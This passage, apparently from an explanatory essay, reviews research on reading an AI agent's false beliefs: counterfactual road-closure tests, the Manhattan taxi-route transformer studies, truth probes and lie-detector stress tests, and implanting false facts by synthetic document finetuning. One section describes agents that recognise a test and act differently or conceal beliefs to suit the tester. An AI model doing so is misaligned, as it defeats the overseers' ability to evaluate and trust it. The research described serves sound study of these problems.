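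An earlier paper, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), considers agents that do adapt. The agent finds out which change has occurred and must respond well without further training. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some new treatment. To make good decisions there at once, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent responds optimally to a large enough set of such changes, a model of the causes and effects that matter to its goal can be recovered from its choices. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the agent's regret, and the model may omit weak causal links.

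The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its choice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains it with an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden condition determines which one works. The tester sets the share α of patients who have the condition, tells the agent what α is, and raises α until the agent switches treatments.

Suppose one treatment cures half of all patients, while the other cures 90 per cent of those with the condition and 10 per cent of those without. Let α be the probability that a patient has the condition. An agent that knows the cure rates switches between treatments when 0.1 + 0.8α = 0.5, at α = 0.5. If it believes that the second treatment cures only 70 per cent of patients with the condition, it switches at about 0.67. A tester who knows the other numbers can calculate the false belief from this switching point.

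This also shows that we can get numbers out of an agent that looks only one step ahead by varying the odds it faces. The requirements are demanding, though. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant part of its environment, including random mixtures of changes. Richens and Everitt's proof also covers only decisions that don't alter that environment. They expect that an agent that adapts to fewer changes would still reveal part of its causal model.

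These theorems are compatible with the pessimistic one because Bellot and colleagues consider an agent observed on a single task, where many beliefs lead to the same choices. Observing the agent pursue another goal rules out the beliefs that would have led it to choose differently, and changing the environment rules out some that no goal can. But we can infer much from an agent's choices only if it is competent across all those goals or changes, and a specialised agent like the one on road A has not shown that competence.

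### Designing a test

A *counterfactual test* puts an agent in a situation that its own choices would not have produced. There are several ways to do this, and they bear on the two unknowns differently. For the delivery agent:

| Test | What it shows about the agent's beliefs | What it shows about the roads |
|---|---|---|
| Close A | It rates C at least as highly as B | C is worth 2 |
| Force a trip on B | Nothing, unless it states what it expects | B is worth 6 |
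| Offer a growing bonus for B | It rates B 9 below A | B is worth 6, once it goes there |
| Set a new goal, such as passing the post office | Which road it thinks goes there | Whether that road does |

Several of the earlier experiments fit this pattern. Korkmaz forced Atari agents to take their second choice, and the exams without a correct answer removed a language model's first choice. A detour likewise prevents a model that gives directions from using its first choice of route.

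The bonus is the most informative of these tests for an agent that can take an announced payment into account. With A open and worth 10, the agent switches to B when the bonus for B passes 9, so it must value B at 1 without the bonus. It switches to C when the bonus for C passes 5, so it values C at 5. An agent with true beliefs would switch to B at 4 and to C at 8. A simple reinforcement-learning agent would not react to an announcement. It would have to drive down B to discover the bonus, and the trip would also correct the belief that the tester was trying to measure.

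It is therefore better to test copies of an agent that all start from the same state, or to stop the agent from learning during the test. It also makes sense to measure beliefs before forcing actions, because forced trips can be expensive or dangerous, and the tester can then save them for the roads whose ranking would matter most if A closed.

The bonus also has to be something the agent wants. The agent from the first section that maximises its time on main roads would ignore any amount of money. A tester who assumed it wanted money would conclude that it thinks B is very bad, although it knows exactly what B is worth. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour always fits many pairings of a goal with a model. Tests of beliefs therefore depend on independent evidence about the goal, such as evidence that the agent responds to payments on roads it knows well.

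### What the tests cost

The bonus test takes few offers when there are only a few options. If the switching point lies between 0 and 20, a tester can find it to within 0.1 in eight offers by repeatedly halving the range. Testing nine rejected roads this way would take 72 offers.

A complete model takes far more questions. The environment in Richens and colleagues' experiments has 20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible next states, which makes 2,000 probabilities. With 25 attempts in each goal, repeatedly halving the range takes about five questions per probability, or 10,000 in total, for a world much simpler than a board game. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent answers each question the same way every time. If it chose partly at random, taking its preferred option only 60 per cent of the time, the tester would have to repeat each question about 100 times to be 97 per cent sure of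 the answer, which brings the total to a million. For the method based on changes to the environment, Levine lists the number of experiments needed as an open problem.

The agent must also be able to handle the goals it is given. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, and many of them are bizarre. Cifuentes shows that the agent only needs to be competent at a much smaller set of goals, each of which offers just two sequences, such as finding the crossing open once or finding it closed four times in a row. This is an improvement, but even these goals are unlike anything a delivery agent meets in training, so a strange response may only mean that the agent did not understand the goal.

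A tester usually doesn't need to learn the agent's whole model, but does have to choose which shifts to try. If a town has 20 stretches of road and each can be open or closed, there are over a million combinations. But if each stretch closes on 1 per cent of mornings, independently of the others, then at most two are closed on 99.9 per cent of mornings. A tester could try all 210 ways to close one or two stretches. However, closures are not always independent. A flood closes many roads at once, and a wrong ranking could do the most harm on those mornings.

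### Agents that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that the agent acts the same way in deployment as in the test. That may not hold if the agent can tell a staged closure from a real one. Its policy can select one action when A is closed for a test and another when A is really closed, and the tester observes only the first. This is the coverage problem again, since even many staged closures provide no data on how the agent acts in a real one.

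An agent can mislead the tester without hiding anything. If it notices something artificial, it might take more care, perhaps by checking a map it would normally ignore, and then take B. The tester would record a correct ranking. A language model might treat the description of a closure as a story and answer as a character in it would, so the tester would record the character's beliefs instead of the model's. An agent that does conceal its beliefs is a worse problem, because it can choose its answers to suit the tester.

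Making tests more realistic helps, though a tester can't easily prove that an agent hasn't noticed it is being tested. A more direct check is to compare the agent's choices in staged closures with its choices in real ones. If A closes on one morning in a thousand, a single van would encounter a real closure about once every three years. A company with 1,000 vans in different towns would encounter about one a day.

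## Does getting lost on a detour show that a model has a false map?

An agent that does badly when a tester closes a road may already have been wrong about the other roads, or it may have known them and lost its way. Its route can look the same in both cases. A set of models that give taxi directions illustrates the difference well, because one group of researchers tested their outputs in 2024 and another examined the internals of the same models in 2026.

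In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed the start, the destination, one compass direction for each stretch of street, and an end marker. The models learned only to predict the next item in the list and never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

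The researchers made three sets of routes. The first contained the shortest path for each of about 3 million real taxi rides. The second contained the shortest paths after the researchers added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks. The model trained on shortest paths gave a valid route for 99 per cent of new trips, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible.

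Then came the detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's turn with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. They made sure that it could still reach the destination in under 100 moves. These are the shares of routes that stayed valid:

| Chance of replacing each turn | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on shortest paths with traffic | Trained on random walks |
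|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-path rides average about 38 turns, so replacing 1 per cent of turns would put a detour in only about a third of the rides. Since the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, a single detour must usually have been enough to make a route invalid. Without detours, the three models look about equally good.

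### Two tests for a hidden map

Vafa and colleagues argue that the models fail on detours because they never learned a coherent map. A high rate of legal turns doesn't show that a model has one. In a game of Connect 4 played until a 1,000-row board is full, for example, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal next move in over 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

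The paper therefore tests longer sequences of turns. Its *compression* test uses two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, for example north then east, and east then north. The same sequences of turns are legal after both routes. The test samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route and checks whether the model gives every turn in them a probability above 1 per cent after the second.

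The *distinction* test uses two different corners. Suppose both have exits to the north and east, but the road north runs for three blocks from one corner and only two from the other. The same single moves are legal from both corners, but "north, north, north" is legal from only one. *Recall* is the share of such sequences that the model also accepts from only one corner, and *precision* is the share of sequences the model accepts from only one corner that really are legal from only that corner.

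| | Shortest paths | With traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction, recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Distinction, precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |

Compression is a strict test because a model fails the whole pair if it gets one turn wrong. If each continuation has 30 turns, the test checks 900 turns. A model that wrongly rejected one turn in 1,000, independently each time, would pass only 41 per cent of the time. So the random-walk model's 50 per cent could come from rare errors or from a bad map.

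Vafa and colleagues considered whether the models had the right map and just made occasional mistakes. They had each model give directions for 6,400 random trips and drew a map of the streets that these directions implied. Whenever a model took a turn that didn't exist, their algorithm added the street that best fit the rest of the route. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with turns mislabelled at random, at the model's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that occasional mistakes alone did not explain the model's map.

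Vafa gave the same interpretation in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), saying that a right turn produced a completely different map of Manhattan than a left turn did.

### A good map inside the model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the internal activity of the random-walk model, the one behind the map with impossible streets. They averaged this activity over many visits to each intersection, then used the averages to work out where the taxi was on new rides. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this gave the right answer on at least 90 per cent of visits.

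They also trained probes to read where each legal turn would lead, including turns the taxi did not take. At intersections not used to train them, the probes identified the correct next intersection 89.2 per cent of the time. This is the study's most important result for this topic, because it shows that the model had fairly accurate information about where the other streets went.

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses its record of the taxi's position by editing that record. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they subtracted the pattern for its current intersection and added the pattern for another intersection, from which a different turn would reach the same destination. The model gave the turn that was right for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It never gave that turn without the edit, and gave it 8 per cent of the time when they used the pattern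 for a random intersection instead.

This model took turns that don't exist because it can mistake one intersection for another. It stores about 4,500 intersection patterns in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of their variation fits into 244 of these, so the patterns overlap. If the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. The model then picks a turn that may exist only at the wrong intersection. Most of these mistakes are harmless, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar patterns, and the model can recover its position from its memory of earlier intersections.

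The signal is weakest when the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination. Positions with at least 60 moves made and 20 to go accounted for 0.1 per cent of all positions on ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent on the random trips used to draw the map. On the random trips, 57 per cent of the illegal turns occurred at these positions.

This probably explains why the control map looked so much better. If one turn in a correct route is mislabelled, every later turn still fits the true streets. But a lost taxi can take several turns in a row that make sense only from a different location, and an algorithm that assumes the taxi isn't lost has to add nonexistent streets to connect them.

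The failures on the compression test have a similar cause. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair the model's activity placed both taxis at the correct shared corner. The errors arose later, along the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes to the corner fixed and changed only the destination, the score fell from 98 per cent for destinations up to 4 moves away to 17 per cent for those more than 60 moves away.

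### How much of the detour problem is lost position?

Beckmann and colleagues used a harder version of the detour test, which replaces 75 per cent of turns with the legal turn that the model rates lowest. That turn almost always leads away from the destination. A single forced turn did not noticeably weaken the position signal, but many together put the taxi on a long, strange route far from its destination.

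The random-walk model reached its destination on 63.1 per cent of these rides. (Vafa and colleagues had measured 51 per cent, apparently on only about 100 rides.) When Beckmann and colleagues added the pattern for the true intersection after every move, success rose to 71.9 per cent. This confirms that losing track of its position was part of the model's problem. But the correction removed only about a quarter of the failures, so the experiment doesn't show that this problem explains them all.

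Other edits give better evidence about the illegal turns. On the random trips, the researchers removed the activity for wrong intersections just before an illegal turn and left the true signal in place. Across the four main types of failure, this eliminated 63 to 90 per cent of the probability the model gave to illegal turns. However, about 11 per cent of detour rides ended because the model stopped in the wrong place, which is a different mistake.

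A comparison with smaller models supports the same explanation. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained these models on the same random walks, but for six passes through the data instead of one. With 75 per cent random detours, an ordinary small model's routes stayed valid 85 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the original large model. A small model that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached 95 per cent.

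Beckmann and colleagues also looked inside these models. The ordinary small model had a slightly worse map by their measure, with 81.9 per cent of streets readable, compared with 89.2 per cent in the large model. But on the random trips, the small model lost its position on only 0.56 per cent of steps, compared with 1.52 per cent for the large model. So a model can score better on detours without having a better map.

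### Why good routes teach little about rejected turns

The same measurements give a very different picture of the models that learned from good routes:

| | Shortest paths | With traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where moving the taxi internally usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Intersections whose full set of legal turns can be read | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
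| Turns whose next intersection can be read | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Success with 75% of turns forced | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The shortest-path model represented roughly which way its destination lay. Beckmann and colleagues found an internal compass in it and could steer the taxi in a chosen direction with a typical error of 26 degrees, compared with 18 in the random-walk model. But the shortest-path model seems to lack a usable map of the streets between the taxi and its destination.

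The training method suggests why. At every step, the penalty is $-\log p$, where p is the probability the model gave to the turn that the training route took. Suppose every training route to Harlem through a certain corner goes north. The road east is open but slower, and there is no road west. Training raises the probability of north and pushes the other two towards zero. On this trip, distinguishing a slow road from one that doesn't exist would not reduce the model's penalty.

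A model trained on shortest paths can learn from trips to other destinations that the road east is open. But none of its training paths includes a taxi that went east by mistake and still has to get to Harlem, which is the situation after a detour. A random walk takes each open road about equally often, so the best prediction at this corner is about 50 per cent north, 50 per cent east and 0 per cent west. A model trained on random walks has to learn which roads exist to predict this well. Its training data also includes many routes that wander away from the destination and come back.

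The random-walk model also had the advantage of about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-path model and a network about 17 times as large. The model trained with traffic used the same large network and processed about 8.4 billion items in training, against 4.7 billion for the random-walk model, but it did almost as badly as the shortest-path model. The kind of route therefore seems to matter more than the size of the network or the length of training.

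Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on small grids, using networks of one size. A model that learned to predict random walks on a 4 × 4 grid developed an internal coordinate system and predicted a legal next step 98.3 per cent of the time on a 5 × 5 grid. A model that learned to produce shortest paths was perfect on its own task but found only 3.6 per cent of the straight routes across the larger grid. These scores come from different tasks, so the gap exaggerates the difference between the models. The internal evidence is more convincing. By the eighth of its twelve layers, the random-walk model no longer needed the record of past directions, while the shortest-path model relied on it throughout.

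Vafa and colleagues found another example in the board game Othello, where they tested one model trained on championship games and another trained on randomly generated ones. When they replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, only 5 per cent of the championship-trained model's games stayed legal, compared with 97 per cent of the other model's. Strong players avoid bad moves, so their games contain little evidence about what happens after one.

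### How can the same model score 91 and 12.7 per cent?

Vafa and colleagues also trained a probe on the shortest-path model, and it identified the taxi's current intersection 91 per cent of the time. That figure is a share of positions along rides, while the 12.7 per cent in the table above is a share of intersections, so the two do not conflict.

Suppose 20 of a town's 100 intersections get 80 per cent of the traffic. A probe that is always right at those 20, and right half the time at the other 80, is right on 90 per cent of visits. But only the 20 busy intersections pass a test that requires 90 per cent accuracy at each one. Shortest paths probably concentrate on main routes like this, whereas random walks spread out more.

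The results also depend on how researchers read the model's activity. A trained probe can learn whatever combination of activity best separates the intersections, while Beckmann and colleagues' main method only compares the activity with an average for each intersection. When they tried both on the shortest-path model, the trained probe was right 92.3 per cent of the time, close to Vafa and colleagues' 91 per cent, and the averages were right 53.9 per cent of the time. But the averages worked better for changing the taxi's location inside the model, succeeding 35.5 per cent of the time compared with 20.5 per cent for the probe.

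The 12.7 per cent therefore doesn't show that the model is usually lost on an ordinary ride. It has information about its position most of the time, at least on familiar routes. The low score for streets is also hard to interpret, because at intersections the probes had not trained on, they identified even the taxi's *current* position only 50.3 per cent of the time. Some of the 76.5 per cent of turns they got wrong may reflect trouble reading the taxi's position rather than a mistake about where the street went.

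### False belief, ignorance or neither?

A detour test can reveal a weakness, but it doesn't show whether a false belief about the streets caused it. The random-walk model and the shortest-path model both fail on some detours, but only the shortest-path model seems to have a poor map. A tester who saw only the routes might have blamed the map in both cases, as Vafa and colleagues did.

A lost taxi does seem to have a false belief about where it is. But the model usually represented its position correctly before the detour, and the test put it in the kind of situation where it goes wrong. The detour therefore did not expose an inert false belief. An inert false belief, like the delivery agent's low value for road B, is already present on every ordinary morning.

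Some of the disagreement is about what counts as having a map. Vafa and colleagues define it by behaviour, so a model has recovered the map if it accepts exactly the sequences of turns that the real streets allow. The random-walk model fails that test, whatever it stores internally. Beckmann and colleagues look for stored information that guides the model's choices, and by that standard the model has a good map but sometimes mistakes its position on it. The two definitions resemble the dispositional and representational views of belief from the first section. The difference may not matter to someone who only needs directions, but it affects how to fix the model. If the model has a map but loses its place, training on routes that go far off course would give it practice at keeping its position. A model without a map would first need to learn where the other streets go.

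The internal evidence is also open to dispute. In a second test for streets, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's pattern, gave the model a turn, and checked whether the pattern for the next intersection grew. The correct intersection was among the top five for 93.5 per cent of streets in the large random-walk model, but for only 17.5 per cent in the small model that predicts its own next state. Yet probes could read 94.8 per cent of the small model's streets. The researchers trust the probes more and suggest that the second test is too artificial. They may be right, but they trust the probes partly because the probes gave the result they expected from that model's training.

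It is harder to tell whether the shortest-path model has a false map, because a probe can fail to find the right answer without finding a wrong one. If the model had a false belief about a street, we would expect it to place the end of that street at the same wrong intersection whichever way the taxi had come. If its answers changed with the route, or spread over many intersections, it would be more natural to say that the model doesn't know where the street ends. Beckmann and colleagues report how often the readings are correct, but not whether the wrong ones agree with each other. They also traced the causes of illegal turns only in the random-walk model, so the link between the shortest-path model's poor map and its failures on detours is plausible but untested.

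Training on correct routes can produce something closer to a false belief. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give a small example with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model trained to predict one step ahead learned only the real connections. When they also trained it to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a connection from A to D, which appears in neither route, because D, like C, leads to E. That model has some tendency to predict a street that doesn't exist, and a probe for the connection could find it before the model used it in a route.

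## Can false beliefs be read from a model's internal activity?

A tester who could read an agent's estimate for road B directly would not need to close any roads. This is easy with some agents. DQN calculates a value for every available action, and KataGo gives its estimated chance of winning at each move. A language model has no output labelled "value of road B", so researchers look for the information in the thousands of numbers the model calculates internally as it processes text. They usually do this with a probe, which is simple to train. Showing that the probe's output matches what the model believes, and that the model would act on it, is much harder.

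### Training and testing a probe

A *linear* probe multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results. To build one that tells true statements from false ones, a researcher would:

1. collect statements with known answers, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country"
2. run each statement through the model and record the activity h at one layer, usually at the last word, where the model has processed the whole statement
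3. find the weights w and a constant b that best predict the labels from the activity
4. test the probe on statements it has not seen.

The probe's estimate of the probability that a statement is true is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

If h were just the two numbers 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and b = 0, the total would be 2 and p would be 88 per cent. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log p for true statements and −log(1 − p) for false ones.

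Testing on unseen cases matters because a probe with enough weights can fit any labels. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* studies gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, as it tries to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Each probe takes 8,640 numbers as input, but the grid has only 142 possible states, and before the model starts to reason, each state always produces the same activity. A linear probe could almost certainly learn every label even if someone labelled the states at random. The researchers therefore trained their probes on 80 per cent of the states and tested them on the rest.

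On the unseen states, the probe for the model's location found the exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent for random guessing among the 39 cells. The probe's best guess was within one step of the right cell 95.5 per cent of the time.

The simplest control is to compare the probe with random guessing. Researchers can also train an identical probe on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance on unseen cases. They can also check whether something trivial predicts the answer equally well. In the grid study, a probe predicted how firmly the model favoured one action with a rank correlation of 0.77, but a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.64. Much of what the probe picked up may have been length.

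### The trouble with labels

The labels in a probe's training data are facts about the world, but we want to know what the model believes. Suppose road B is worth 6, but the agent believes it is worth 1. A tester trains a probe to read road values and labels B as 6. Training then pushes the probe to output 6 instead of the agent's belief, if anything in the agent's internal activity makes that possible.

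A better approach is to train the probe only on cases where the agent is probably right, such as roads it often drives down, and then apply it to B. An output of 1 would be evidence that the agent undervalues B. This assumes the agent stores its estimates for familiar and unfamiliar roads in the same way. The tester also still needs another way to find out that B is really worth 6.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make similar assumptions explicit. They propose that an internal representation is more like a belief the better it meets four criteria:

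- **accuracy**: it is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer
- **coherence**: it gives consistent answers to logically related statements
- **uniformity**: the same method of reading it works across different subjects
- **use**: the model relies on it when producing its output.

They treat accuracy as a starting point, and suggest that testers could then use a method that reliably reads true beliefs to look for false ones. Testers can check coherence without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident that it is both even and odd. Likewise, a tester who knows nothing about the roads can check that a probe doesn't rate both "B is better than C" and "C is better than B" as likely.

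*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) offers some evidence that a probe can track a model's belief even when the belief is false. Its probes were trained on true and false statements, then used to score the model's own answers. The paper suggests that the scores reflect the model's beliefs more than the truth, and shows that they help predict whether the model will take an answer back.

### What else might a truth probe track?

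A probe that separates true statements from false ones may have learned something that merely goes along with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier truth probe for LLaMA 30b, a model with about 33 billion parameters. They trained it on statements about several subjects and tested it on a subject they had left out. Then they tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the ranges of accuracy across three layers:

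| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right about only 18 per cent of the negated facts. The actual probes did better than that, but mostly worse than guessing. The results in the last column are stronger evidence against the probes, because the ones tested there had also been trained on the original versions of the test statements.

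More varied training data can fix the problem with negation, but Herrmann and Levinstein see a deeper problem in having to train probes on settled facts, which are also widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that had learned to detect what most people would agree with would score just as well. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) adds that a probe might track what a person mentioned in the text would believe. Tracking other people's opinions would be a serious flaw in a probe for inert false beliefs, because it could reflect the common opinion of road B when the agent's own opinion was different.

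Researchers can check whether a probe tracks truth, rather than something that usually accompanies it, by testing it on cases where the two differ. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this with eight probes from earlier research. They had three language models answer questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

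On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But the correct answers all followed an ordinary prompt, and the wrong ones all followed a prompt to play a character, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt was used. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, the score of a probe that reads the model's response to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

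Another probe kept its score of 0.90 in that test but scored only 0.03 in a different one, where the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the instruction asked for square brackets, and the choices for the sum of 7 and 6 were "(13)" and "[11]". The low score means the probe almost always favored the answer that followed the instruction.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions where the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly. It scored 0.98 when both answers followed the same character prompt, and 1.00 on the formatting test. The perfect score is expected because they designed the training data to remove the confusion that test checks for, but the improvement with the characters is real progress. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly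 on all three of the researchers' tests for specific confusions but only 0.17 with the characters.

The tests excluded every question that the normal assistant got wrong, so they measure how well a probe can recover a *true* belief from a model that is saying something else. A probe could pass all of them and still be unable to read a false belief.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so researchers also edit the model's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If an edit makes the model represent "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

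With an inert false belief, this check runs into a special difficulty. If a researcher changes the delivery agent's internal value for B from 1 to 6, it still takes A, because A is worth 10. The same thing would happen if the number played no part in the agent's decisions. Correcting an inert belief therefore can't show that the agent uses it unless the situation changes too:

| Internal edit | Choice with A open | Choice with A closed |
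|---|---|---|
| None | A | C |
| Correct B from 1 to 6 | A | B |
| Correct C from 5 to 2 | A | C |
| Raise B from 1 to 12 | B | B |
| Lower C from 5 to 0 | A | B |

Correcting the agent's estimate for C has no effect, whether A is open or closed. To show that the agent uses this estimate, the researcher would have to lower it below 1 while A is closed or raise it above 10 while A is open.

Raising the number for B to 12 makes the agent take B even with A open, which shows that the number enters into its ordinary choices. A test with A closed is still needed, because the agent might decide differently then, for instance by consulting a map. An edit that large could also push the activity into a range that never occurs naturally. Raising the number gradually would be more convincing. If the agent switches to B at the expected values, 10 with A open and 5 with A closed, and random edits of the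 same size do nothing, the number is very likely the agent's estimate of B.

A failed edit is harder to interpret. In the grid study, an edit intended to make gpt-oss-20b choose a particular action succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as a random edit of equal size. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 words or word fragments of its reasoning redirected the action in 20.8 per cent of cases. The researchers conclude that these edits don't reliably control the action, but don't claim that the model ignores the information. By contrast, Beckmann and colleagues' edits to the taxi model's position usually produced the intended turn.

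Herrmann and Levinstein also argue that if a model represents truth poorly and its errors do not affect its performance, calling those representations "beliefs" is not worthwhile. That seems right for a representation that is wrong about almost everything. But the delivery agent could use one set of estimates, most of them correct, to choose among hundreds of roads every day. Its estimate for B would then be a mistake within a system that clearly works as a set of beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves want methods that could find mistaken beliefs in a model whose overall performance seems satisfactory.

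### False beliefs that researchers implanted

The cleanest way to test a method for reading beliefs is to give a model a known false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model false beliefs through *synthetic document finetuning*. For each false claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true, then had a language model produce 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

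They did this for 24 facts in four classes:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

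For comparison, they also tried stating the fact in the model's prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions, and editing the model's weights directly. Direct editing mostly failed, but prompting and training both produced models that applied the fact in new contexts. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when writing recipes and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

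In debates with another model, prompted models often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and some argued back. Telling a trained model "You were just finetuned on something false" only slightly reduced its belief. Longer reasoning did not consistently help Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, abandon any of six implanted facts.

Implanting worked worst for the egregiously false facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. For another egregiously false fact, the model's answers agreed with the fact 80 per cent of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50 per cent after the same amount of training on 2,000. The probability that the original model gave to a false fact predicted fairly well whether implanting would succeed.

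Slocum and colleagues then applied an ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions. Except for the most egregious claims, it usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. This is encouraging for reading false beliefs, because the probe followed what the researchers had taught the model rather than the truth. But it did the same for claims that the model had only seen in its prompt and would soon abandon under pressure, so it could not distinguish a lasting belief from one adopted for a single conversation.

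A stricter probe gave a different result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested whether the probes could find the falsehoods in the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted false facts, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that instead.

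Implanted beliefs also differ from inert ones in how they arise. Slocum and colleagues repeated the same falsehood to the model in thousands of documents, whereas the delivery agent is wrong about B because it has almost no information about B. Such a weakly held error might leave a much fainter trace and be easier to correct.

### Believing or playing a role?

A model that passes all these tests might still be only pretending to believe the false fact. If it treats the fact as a cue to play along, it can answer questions, write code and estimate costs as if the fact were true, and a high score would show only that it pretends well.

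Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions and multiple-choice tests, but much worse when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. The models trained on documents held up better, so they were probably not pretending in the same way. But a model that pretended more consistently would also hold up under questioning, so no test based on answers alone can fully rule out pretending.

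A model's internal activity may help reveal its false beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and used truth probes to score false claims that each character would have believed. The scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. For comparison, they also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. That comparison used false claims on other topics, including denials of historical atrocities.

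| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on a character's answers changed what the model said but hardly changed how it represented the claims. The other two kinds of training produced similar behaviour but different probe scores, so behaviour alone doesn't reliably show what has changed inside a model. The last row used different claims, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

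The probe scores should be interpreted cautiously. Training on a character's answers raised the scores of the false historical claims by only 0.05, to 0.43. They therefore started at about 0.38, well above the average score for false statements. People once believed these claims and wrote them down, so the probe may partly track how familiar or plausible a statement sounds, as Levinstein and Herrmann feared.

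Sturgeon and colleagues also found that prompting a model to play a character changed its representation of truth very little, whereas in Slocum and colleagues' experiments a prompt alone flipped the probe's output. Scoring probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got results similar to their original ones when they rescored their statements with a method like Slocum and colleagues'. However, their prompts described a character, while Slocum and colleagues' made a persuasive case for one specific fact.

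Training a model to do well on a measure of belief creates a further problem. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to build a single model that would believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions about new facts, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

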